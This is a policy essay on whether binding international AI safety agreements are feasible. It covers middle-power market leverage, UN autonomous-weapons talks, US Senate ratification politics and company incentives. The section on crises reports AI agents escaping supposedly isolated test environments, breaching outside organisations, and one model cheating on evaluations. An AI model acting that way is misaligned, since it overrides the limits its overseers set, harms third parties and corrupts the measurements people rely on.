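If neither the United States nor China will start a binding agreement, countries with large markets but few frontier developers could. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that the task now falls to these "middle powers" because both leading powers have chosen competition over cooperation on safety.

The main attempt so far is the Norwegian and Finnish appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed it on 21 September. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The appeal calls on companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they deploy a model, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also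 asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

The organisers made the appeal easy to sign. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that they chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally favoured a new body within the UN, but left its form open to avoid putting off governments with reservations about the UN. He hoped that growing support would eventually bring in the United States and China. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United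 States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. The appeal is not binding and sets no technical thresholds.

In October, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed a way to put pressure behind such demands. Middle powers would make access to their combined markets depend on safety requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their article. A developer would comply if its expected profits in those markets exceeded the cost of the tests and the delay. The middle powers could do this without first getting Washington's consent. Once American developers were meeting the rule abroad, they might even want it at home, because it would also bind competitors that didn't sell abroad. DuPont similarly preferred an international limit on CFCs to a purely American one.

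The size of the group matters a great deal because a developer could more easily delay its release in a small group of countries than in one that included India and Japan. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members as countries that could take part. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among the first signatories of the September appeal, though more than 30 leaders had endorsed it by late October.

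The group's members would also need the models they were threatening to exclude. In early 2026 the United States and China hosted around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, and in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models between them, compared with 13 from everyone else. If a developer refused the tests, the group's hospitals, businesses, banks and cyber defenders would all lose access to its models. Washington could also retaliate, as it threatened to do against countries that supported the shipping levy.

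Even if the plan succeeded, it would not cover models that developers keep for internal use. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations happened during developers' tests, so a rule about products on sale might not have prevented them. Middle powers could require companies to follow safety rules everywhere as a condition of selling in their markets, but they would need inspectors inside laboratories in the United States and China.

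### All states through the United Nations

A UN process avoids having to choose which states join first. Every government can take part from the beginning, including the many that would face the risks but have no frontier AI developer. China's support for UN governance is another advantage, though it reveals little about what limits China would accept. Beijing could support a UN process while expecting American opposition to prevent any binding limits.

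The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons showed how hard it can be to turn wide support into binding rules. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The Red Cross, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), said that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations on a treaty. An expert group had also agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

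Russia held up the conference from the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings. A clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

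*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording then changed. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that by Friday delegates were considering a non-binding deal. During the night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the text still provided for states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included the prohibitions.

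Løvold supports a treaty, and he blames both Russia and the United States in his title. Other accounts confirm that the United States opposed binding rules, including Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters and also lists Russia and Israel as opponents. Løvold says that American and Russian delegates both weakened the text. But the final objections he describes came from Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Much of the bargaining was private, so it isn't clear whether the United States would have blocked negotiations if Russia had agreed to them.

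The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible. But the consensus rule will continue to apply, so the states that weakened the mandate can also block the result. The majority made repeated concessions to keep Russia and the United States on board, and neither had to promise anything in return.

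Supporters could move to a forum that decides by vote. Governments that wanted to ban landmines did this when they left the same convention's process and concluded their own treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. The ban still does a lot of good without them, because each member that gives up mines makes its own territory safer, but a frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would do far less. Voting also doesn't remove a powerful opponent's influence. The International Maritime Organization could have adopted its shipping levy by vote, but American pressure still helped to delay it.

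In Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a common AI framework within a year, which faces the same difficulty. He also wanted states to conclude a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but they have now given themselves until 2028 just to develop one. A non-binding framework would be a more realistic goal for 2027.

The G20, the group of major economies, is a smaller forum that includes the United States, China and many of the middle powers. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. In his UN address, Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed Britain to lead on a global AI agreement, and AI will be central to the presidency, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Støre also wants the G7 and G20 to do more, because he sees them as more focused than the UN. Britain did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish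 appeal, but on 12 November it agreed with Norway to look for ways their initiatives could support each other (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The G20 cannot make binding law, and its leaders normally issue joint statements by consensus. It would probably help most by getting the United States and China to accept common definitions, such as what counts as a serious incident, that a treaty could use later.

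### Whether only a crisis will open the way

Efforts to reach an agreement currently stall whichever states are brought in first, so some people expect governments to act only after a disaster. In June 2026, the British think tank Chatham House made a milder claim, that earlier cyber crises had shown middle powers to be stronger together. The claim that only a crisis will lead to an agreement is harder to defend, and events in the summer of 2026 partly tested it.

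In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. According to Uppsala University, OpenAI had been testing with lowered safeguards when its containment failed, while Anthropic had misconfigured its test environments. In June, METR had warned that one of the OpenAI models involved cheated so much on tests that its abilities could not be measured reliably.

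Governments responded to the incidents. The September appeal cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. The United States and China announced their incident channel later that week. In October, according to Chatham House, Britain's AI minister said the government would consider legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents. But no government accepted a new international duty, and Trump was still rejecting international regulation in November. Concerns from people at AI companies also prompted the appeal, according to Støre, who launched it with Stubb.

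These incidents may have been too small to test the claim that only a crisis will work, since they caused far less harm than a pandemic or a major industrial accident. But if every incident that fails to produce a treaty counts as too small, the claim can't be proved wrong, and it doesn't help negotiators decide what to do now. A larger disaster might also push governments apart, since each could blame the other's developers, or take control of its own and race harder.

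The history of the ozone treaty suggests that alarming events play a more modest role. The Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985, added urgency to the talks, but governments had already been discussing the problem for years. The 1988 finding of ozone losses over the northern hemisphere only helped to tighten an existing agreement. Scher and colleagues similarly want a treaty text and verification methods ready for when leaders decide to act. The MIRI team also expects a halt to become harder to enforce with each year of waiting, as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more widely available.

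### The case against AI safety treaties

Critics also object to the goal itself, because a treaty signed now could easily regulate the wrong thing. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with a given amount of computing power. A limit that looked strict in 2026 might therefore ban harmless models at first and allow dangerous ones a few years later.

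The MIRI draft addresses this by letting a technical body change the thresholds immediately when delay would be dangerous, unless the executive council objects. That would keep the limits up to date, but governments might find the treaty harder to accept because others could later tighten the rules they had agreed to. A treaty about procedures would go out of date more slowly. For example, a duty to report an AI agent's escape from a test environment doesn't depend on how much computing power was used to train the agent.

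A treaty could also do harm if only careful countries joined. The MIRI team warns that responsible developers would then slow down while reckless ones continued, which could leave the reckless ones with the most powerful systems. It replies that a coalition that controls chips could hold outsiders back. That is fairly convincing if both the United States and China are members, but much less so if China stays out. The objection is therefore a good reason for the United States not to halt alone, but not a reason to refuse a joint agreement.

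Enforcement carries its own dangers. Under the MIRI draft, members could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions, then with cyber operations, and finally by seizing or disabling its hardware, even in a country that had never joined. If that country had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centres could start a war. The draft would also ban some research and have inspectors interview scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could create openings for authoritarian governments, expose sensitive information and mean giving up useful technology. They argue that a race to superintelligence is worse, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A reader who thinks the risk is far lower has good reason to reject a treaty with these powers.

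These objections apply mostly to a halt. The leaders who signed the September appeal asked for testing, incident reports and possibly a new institution, and a treaty limited to those measures could work without military enforcement. But it would do less than a halt to reduce the danger that worries MIRI most, because developers could keep building more powerful systems as long as they tested and reported them. Trump's objection is broader because he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. How far testing would stifle it depends mainly on how long the tests take and whether testers can stop a release.

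In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates in middle powers are wasting their effort on an unrealistic search for leverage over American and Chinese developers. He would rather they worked on making the use of AI go well in their own countries, which he considers achievable and neglected. According to *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, a forum post that summarises his argument, he thinks the current approach was always a long shot and is now harmful.

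Leicht is right that the September appeal gave its signatories no new power over developers. But LaForge and Orr also propose that middle powers share testing facilities and set up common systems for monitoring incidents. A country could use these to decide whether a model was safe for its own hospitals or power grid, even if no treaty followed. Leicht's criticism applies more strongly to conditional market access, because a government that threatened to exclude American models could lose access to them and face retaliation without changing how anyone in the United States or China builds AI.

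## How domestic approval limits what negotiators can sign

In 1988 the American political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A government's negotiators bargain over a text with foreign governments, and at the same time they bargain over what is acceptable with their own legislators, ministries, armed forces and interest groups. A concession that satisfies a rival government, such as extra inspections, might lose the votes of a dozen senators at home.

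A country's *win-set*, in Putnam's term, is the set of all agreements that would win approval there. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so large win-sets make agreement more likely. But a small win-set is useful in bargaining. Negotiators who can show that their legislature would reject a worse deal have a good reason to refuse one. Foreign governments can push harder against a leader who could get almost anything approved.

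A government's win-set, the set of agreements it could get approved at home, may be too small to overlap with those of other governments. A government may also misjudge its own legislature, sign in good faith and then fail to ratify, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

### A concession that wins the Senate and loses the treaty

Suppose the United States and China have drafted a treaty that lets foreign inspectors enter 80 per cent of each country's large AI data centres. If all 100 US senators vote, the treaty needs 67 votes, and 58 senators support it. The president offers to exempt data centres that the armed forces use, which lowers the share open to inspectors to 60 per cent. The exemption wins over 15 opponents who were worried about military secrets, but loses 4 supporters who think the treaty now leaves out the most dangerous systems. The treaty now has 58 + 15 − 4 = 69 votes,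 two more than it needs.

But China has to accept the new text too. Suppose its leaders won't go below 70 per cent, because they fear the United States would move its most advanced training into exempt military sites. Then the original text is only in China's win-set, and the revised text is only in the American one.

A compromise at 70 per cent might not help. If a narrower exemption won over 8 opponents but lost 2 supporters, the treaty would have 64 votes and still fail. With these numbers, no share of data centres would satisfy both Beijing and 67 senators.

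If China's minimum were 50 per cent instead, the 60 per cent text would work. The Senate's resistance would then help the American negotiators, who could truthfully say that 80 per cent would never pass. The Chinese negotiators would have to judge whether this was true or a bargaining tactic, and could get it wrong.

The president could also leave the treaty text unchanged and offer opponents something outside it, such as money for secure military computing. The side payment would need to win over only nine senators, as long as it lost no existing supporters. China would still get its 80 per cent, though its leaders might object if they thought the extra military spending cancelled the treaty's benefits.

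### Approval in the United States and China

An American treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. The House of Representatives has no vote on the treaty itself, but it votes on any law needed to carry the treaty out. A ratified treaty binds later administrations under international law, although presidents have withdrawn from some treaties without asking the Senate.

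Congress can also approve an agreement by passing an ordinary measure in both chambers. Richard Nixon used this route in 1972 for the Interim Agreement, which froze parts of the American and Soviet missile forces for five years. *The Ratification Premium*, by the political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, reports that it passed 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. A simple majority is enough in principle, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic. For AI, one advantage of this route is that a single act could approve the agreement and place duties on developers. Those duties would remain American law until Congress repealed them, even if a later president left the agreement.

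A president acting alone can make an agreement in days, and a successor can end it just as quickly. Acting alone also gives the president no new power over companies. Without a federal law requiring developers to report safety incidents, a president could promise to share what the government knows, but would struggle to promise that developers will tell the government anything. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September involves that kind of promise. The administration has also limited its own options on testing. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, though any president could revoke the order.

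Negotiators often try to avoid the legislature. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that a wish to avoid passing new legislation was one of the pressures that shaped talks on nuclear inspections. He suggests that governments begin with a limited system for verifying AI rules, whose legal powers they could extend later. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. A modest American testing law would be similarly useful, because a later treaty could rely on powers that Congress had already granted.

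China's constitution gives the State Council, the country's cabinet, the power to conclude treaties, but the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. A 1990 law requires the committee's approval for several kinds of treaty, including political treaties and those that conflict with existing Chinese laws. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself. The Communist Party's leaders make the real decision beforehand, and the Standing Committee is very unlikely to reject a treaty they want.

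China still has a win-set. The army, the security services and the ministries that promote Chinese industry can all argue against a text before the leadership decides, but they mostly do so in private. The leadership can also sign a treaty and leave it unratified. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and had not ratified it nearly three decades later.

Putnam argued that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have more trouble convincing others that opposition at home prevents them from accepting a deal. American negotiators can support that claim by pointing to a public vote count. China and the United States also have different reasons to doubt that the other's promise will last. A Chinese commitment does not depend on the next election, but no independent court or legislature could stop the leadership from abandoning it. An American president faces more checks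 on abandoning a commitment, but a new president, who may not support it, takes office every four or eight years.

### What doves have to pay

Kreps and her co-authors argued in 2018 that doves, politicians who put less weight on military strength, can make peace with an adversary but have to give up more to do it than hawks, who are known for toughness toward that adversary. They call the difference the ratification premium. Their argument contradicts the saying that "it takes a Nixon to go to China," which means that only a hawk can make such a peace.

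Their model starts with how a politician values military spending. If a country devotes a share *m* of its resources to its military and its rival devotes *f*, the politician's payoff is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*).

The first part is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of international influence, which depends on its military effort relative to its rival's. A politician with a higher *g* is more hawkish, meaning they care more about that influence.

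Suppose both countries spend 25 per cent and a treaty would cut both to 15. With a *g* of 1.44 for a hawk and 0.64 for a dove, numbers chosen here only to illustrate the formula, the payoffs are:

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Rival cheats and stays at 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

A hawkish president gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, while a dovish president gains either way because he or she already wanted to spend less on the military. Most senators don't have the president's intelligence about the rival, but if a hawk signs, they can infer that the treaty is probably safe. They can't infer this when a dove signs, because a dove might sign even while expecting the rival to cheat.

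A dovish president therefore needs an endorser, usually a senator with defence expertise who knows roughly what the president knows and tends to be more hawkish than the rest of the Senate. That senator can ask for a concession in return. The endorsement still reassures other senators when everyone knows about the concession, because an informed hawk would demand a much larger one to support an unsafe treaty. In the model, the other senators can see the concession and judge from its size whether the treaty is safe. In practice, the concession is usually extra military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. An unrelated favour would look bad and make the endorser's claim about safety harder to believe.

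Kreps and colleagues tested the argument on two pairs of American treaties with Moscow. In 1972 Nixon agreed to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's demands for a new submarine and bomber to win their support for SALT I, the first agreements limiting strategic missiles. His adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been determined to take these steps anyway, so Nixon conceded little.

Jimmy Carter, who had spoken of eliminating all nuclear weapons, signed SALT II in June 1979 and satisfied the Joint Chiefs. But he also needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator whom other senators trusted on military matters. Nunn and two colleagues asked for defence spending to rise by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had requested 3 per cent. Meanwhile, three senators urged him not to violate the spirit of the treaty by expanding forces it didn't limit. On 12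 December he announced an increase of around 4 per cent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration.

George W. Bush's 2002 treaty limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each, and the Senate approved it without a single vote against. Barack Obama's New START lowered the limit to 1,550 but was otherwise fairly similar. Obama promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons when he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, and another $4.1 billion after Republicans made gains in that year's elections. His officials had at least thirty exchanges with Jon Kyl, the Republican senator whose judgement many colleagues were waiting for, but Kyl still opposed the treaty. Obama kept the spending package and secured the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker, and the Senate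 approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

The pattern fits the theory, but there are only four cases. Relations with Moscow were also worse when the two Democrats sought approval, which would have made the task harder for any president. New START gave senators a newly negotiated inspection system to examine, while Bush's treaty relied on one they had already approved. Obama accepted that some modernisation was necessary, so the figure of about $85 billion overstates what he conceded to get the treaty approved. The study is more convincing about how doves can win support through concessions than about exactly how much more they have to concede.

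If the argument applies to AI, Trump could get a deal with China ratified more easily than a Democrat who had campaigned to restrain the industry, because few people would suspect him of wanting limits on American AI for their own sake. Easier ratification doesn't make him more likely to sign such a deal.

A president might also have to concede more to win support for an AI treaty than for an arms treaty. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups get involved in arms control. On issues such as trade, businesses lobby Congress and supply it with information, so more people want something in return for their support, and the president has less of an information advantage. AI is closer to trade in this respect. A senator deciding whether to endorse an AI treaty may well get much of the technical advice from companies the treaty would regulate.

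The obvious side payment to defence hawks would be more money for military AI. If the armed forces used that money to train more powerful systems, they might undermine a treaty to halt such training, though a treaty that only required companies to test commercial models could still work.

### Bringing opponents in early or late

A president who consults likely opponents before signing can still change the text to suit them. But as Kreps and colleagues point out, a senator who gets concessions during the negotiations can't credibly promise not to ask for more before the vote. Carter, for example, failed to placate Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator. His administration let Edward Rowny, a general close to Jackson, represent the Joint Chiefs on the SALT II delegation, but Rowny resigned just before the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

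In other cases presidents and senators dealt with each other at very different stages:

| Case | Who had a say, and when | What they received | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The Joint Chiefs and hawkish senators, mainly after negotiators had settled the text | Four military safeguards | 80–19 in favour |
| Arms Control Observer Group, from 1985 | Senators from both parties, from the start of talks | Briefings and access to negotiators | 93–5 in favour of the 1987 missile treaty |
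| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | The whole Senate, five months before the final conference | No new limits for developing countries, which it had demanded | 95–0 for its conditions, no vote on the protocol |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | The military and weapons laboratories before signature, sceptical senators much less | Money to maintain warheads without testing them | 48–51, defeated |

The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Joint Chiefs feared that it would let the Soviet Union catch up, and they supported it only if the United States kept testing underground, maintained its weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improved its ability to detect foreign tests. President John F. Kennedy confirmed these safeguards in writing to the Senate's leaders two weeks before the vote. Senator Henry Jackson,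 who later attacked SALT II, was one of the treaty's crucial endorsers.

Kennedy could satisfy the military this late because its demands did not require him to reopen the text with Moscow. But those demands reduced what the treaty achieved. After the treaty, the United States carried out more nuclear tests than it had before, all of them underground.

**The Observer Group** was created to involve senators in arms talks before a treaty was signed. By 1985 the Senate had failed to approve three arms treaties signed in the 1970s, and its leaders set up the bipartisan group to follow the new talks in Geneva. Its members met the negotiators and heard about problems as they arose, though the administration still did the bargaining. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched medium-range missiles. Despite this early access, senators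 held up the debate in May 1988 until the two governments had cleared up disagreements over inspections. They also attached a condition limiting how later presidents could reinterpret the treaty. The administration was able to meet both demands.

In July 1997, before the Kyoto climate talks, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a non-binding resolution against signing any climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries also took on new limits in the same period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Many senators who wanted action on climate change voted for it, so the result didn't mean that no senator would accept a treaty.

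The US Senate wanted the Kyoto Protocol to include new commitments for developing countries, but governments had agreed in Berlin two years before the Kyoto conference that the talks would add none. It was therefore clear before the conference opened that no agreement would be acceptable to both the Senate and developing countries. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 anyway, and he never sent it to the Senate. Knowing early what the Senate wanted didn't help the negotiators, because they couldn't get other governments to agree to it.

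The Senate's rejection of the comprehensive test ban in 1999 shows that winning over the military isn't always enough. In 1995, a year before signing the treaty, Clinton announced safeguards that included a large programme to keep warheads reliable without explosions, and the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty. But his administration didn't win over enough senators early on. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take up the treaty for two years. When Democrats demanded action in autumn 1999, the Republican leadership suddenly scheduled a vote. By then Kyl and other opponents had quietly lined up more than enough votes to block the treaty. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but a few others prevented it. Only 7 per cent of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty.

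These cases can't prove that early consultation wins votes. The INF Treaty had several advantages besides the Observer Group. Reagan was a noted hawk, relations with Moscow were improving, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The treaty would very probably have passed without the group. Reagan and Clinton both faced a Senate controlled by the other party, but Clinton was not known as a hawk, and his treaty would have permanently banned American nuclear tests.

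Presidents choose whom to consult and when. A president who expects to win may consult senators to share the credit, while one who expects a close vote may consult widely. Comparing vote results would make consultation look helpful in the first case and harmful in the second, even if it had no effect in either. Governments also abandon some negotiations because of what legislators tell them, and those treaties never reach a vote.

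Other votes make it even harder to tell whether including senators in talks wins their support. Bush's 2002 treaty took only five months to negotiate and passed without opposition. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, two years before it rejected the test ban. Comparing senators who took part in talks with similar senators who did not, on the same treaty, would give stronger evidence. Even that would be hard to interpret, because senators who volunteer to follow negotiations may already be more open to the result.

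These cases give better evidence about when consultation can't work. Consultation can show negotiators the Senate's limits, but they then have to get other governments to accept those limits or offer senators something that changes them. For an AI treaty, this is a reason to consult the hawks on the armed services and intelligence committees before settling how much inspectors may see. If those senators insist on exempting all military computing, it is better to learn that before China has made concessions.

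### Congress after the 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. From January they will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). An AI treaty needs 67 votes if all senators are present, so it would need 11 Republicans even if every Democratic senator supported it. With the same Democratic support, an ordinary bill would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

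Senate Democrats may change the filibuster rule. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, said after his re-election on 1 December that they would soon debate it (Shutt and Figueroa, *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*). A change would make it easier to pass a bill, but it would not lower the two-thirds majorities needed to approve a treaty or override a veto, because the Constitution requires them. Congress also can't make Trump negotiate or ratify a treaty he doesn't want.

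On 23 September, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi, 17 senators urged him to seek a formal agreement with China on standards for developing and testing frontier models. In their letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they also asked for technical means of verifying that both sides complied. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems as well. All 17 were Democrats, so the letter is little guide to the views of the 11 or more Republicans whose votes would decide whether a treaty passed.

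Democrats don't agree among themselves on domestic limits either. The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause work on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The threshold is ten times the level at which the MIRI treaty draft would ban training, so even this bill would leave out some models that the draft would prohibit. The Senate and House versions were both still in committee in late 2026, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the proposal in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national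 emergency'*.

The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because a Republican, Representative Jay Obernolte, wrote it and members of both parties sponsor it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill would require frontier developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The leaders who signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal want much the same measures. If the bill passed, an American president could accept an international agreement on reporting and testing without asking Congress for much new law.

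But the bill's emergency power would probably lose it some conservative votes. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a government with wide discretion to shut down models could use it against companies it dislikes. Cato, a libertarian think tank, wants the power to depend on a clear threshold of harm, and wants the government to defend a shutdown before a judge. Writing those limits into the bill might win over some sceptics without reducing safety much. A court hearing could slow the response to a real emergency, though, unless the government could act first and justify the shutdown afterwards.

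Public opinion favours some kind of action on AI. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press article published by WPXI in early December. An exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Neither figure measures support for an international treaty, and voters worried about a local data centre may not care how the United States deals with China.

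Lawmakers have not decided what a final bill should include, or whether federal rules should replace the growing number of state AI laws. Supporters of federal safety rules could agree to override state laws in return for votes from members who want a single national standard. But they would lose some of their own supporters, since several states have passed stricter rules than Congress has so far. Trump has left room for such a bargain. Shutt and Figueroa quote him predicting that he would veto bills for about a month and then start naming the changes he wanted.

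## Why AI companies support or oppose binding rules

A senator considering an AI treaty will hear differing advice from the companies it would regulate. A company that says it supports regulation may mean only that it does so in principle, which commits it to nothing specific. Supporting a binding national law is a greater commitment, because the law has thresholds, deadlines and penalties. An international agreement would also bind foreign competitors, but it might allow foreign inspectors into the company's data centres.

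A company can support one binding rule and oppose another. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that the two developers had similar ideas about federal regulation but backed different bills in Massachusetts. The bill Anthropic backed required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a weaker bill without that power to sue.

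### What a company can gain from a rule

A developer that sells across the United States would rather follow one set of rules than a different set in each state. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded largely by technology investors, wants a federal framework in place of state laws (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Developers with this motive are likely to support an agreement that overrides local rules, but we can't infer from it how strict that agreement would be. A treaty that set only a minimum standard would do little to make rules uniform, since each country could still add its own requirements.

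A rule can also hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself. The political scientist Amanda Kennard argued in 2020 that this explains why some firms lobby for climate laws that raise their own costs. The utility Xcel Energy, for example, opposed a renewable energy requirement that Colorado's voters approved in 2004. It then found that the rule burdened its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, much more than it burdened Xcel, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard.

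In Kennard's model, two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as they sell more. With numbers chosen here for illustration, a firm's profit is

(30 − 2*c* + *k*)² / 9,

where *c* is what the rule adds to its own cost per unit and *k* is what it adds to its competitor's. Without a rule, each firm earns 100. A rule that adds 3 to both firms' costs leaves each with 81, so both oppose it. A rule that adds 1 to one firm's costs and 5 to the other's raises the first firm's profit to 121 and cuts the second's to 49. A firm gains only if the rule costs its competitor more than twice as much per unit.

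Kennard also examined which of 8,216 American companies lobbied for a 2009 bill to cap carbon emissions. Companies were more likely to support it if their competitors were in areas that relied on coal, though she cautions that this is only a correlation.

Foreign competition weakens a firm's motive to support a rule that burdens its domestic competitor more. If two foreign firms exempt from the rule sell in the same market, the favoured firm gains only if its domestic competitor's added cost is at least four times its own. Genovese (2019) argues that polluting industries are more sensitive to climate agreements when heavily exposed to trade, because they may find it harder to absorb the costs. AI models cross borders more easily than most goods, so a developer that wants to burden its competitors should prefer a rule that also covers foreign ones.

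The economic model fits AI imperfectly because a safety test costs roughly the same whether an AI system has a thousand users or a hundred million, rather than adding a cost to every sale. Large developers would gain from testing requirements mainly if the expense kept smaller developers from releasing a competing system at all.

Some companies may want a slowdown but fear being the only one to slow down. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while one that slows down alone gets nothing. If racing alone brings 4, each developer will race even when it knows the other has slowed down, so a rule needs penalties. If racing alone brings only 2, because the lead isn't worth the danger, each would slow down once it could confirm that the other had. Reliable inspections might then be enough.

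Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which a company gains most by racing while the others slow down. But the article quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, saying that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Anyone who believes this has little to gain from racing alone. In either case, a company that wants assurance that the others will slow down too should ask for a verified rule that binds all its main competitors at once, including those in China.

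Companies may also want clearer liability rules. The New York legislature's RAISE bill required large developers to ensure that their models did not create an "unreasonable" risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. A developer can't be sure what a court will consider unreasonable. It would face less legal risk under a law that listed the required tests and protected companies that passed them. A treaty would help less, because people harmed by a model would normally sue under national law.

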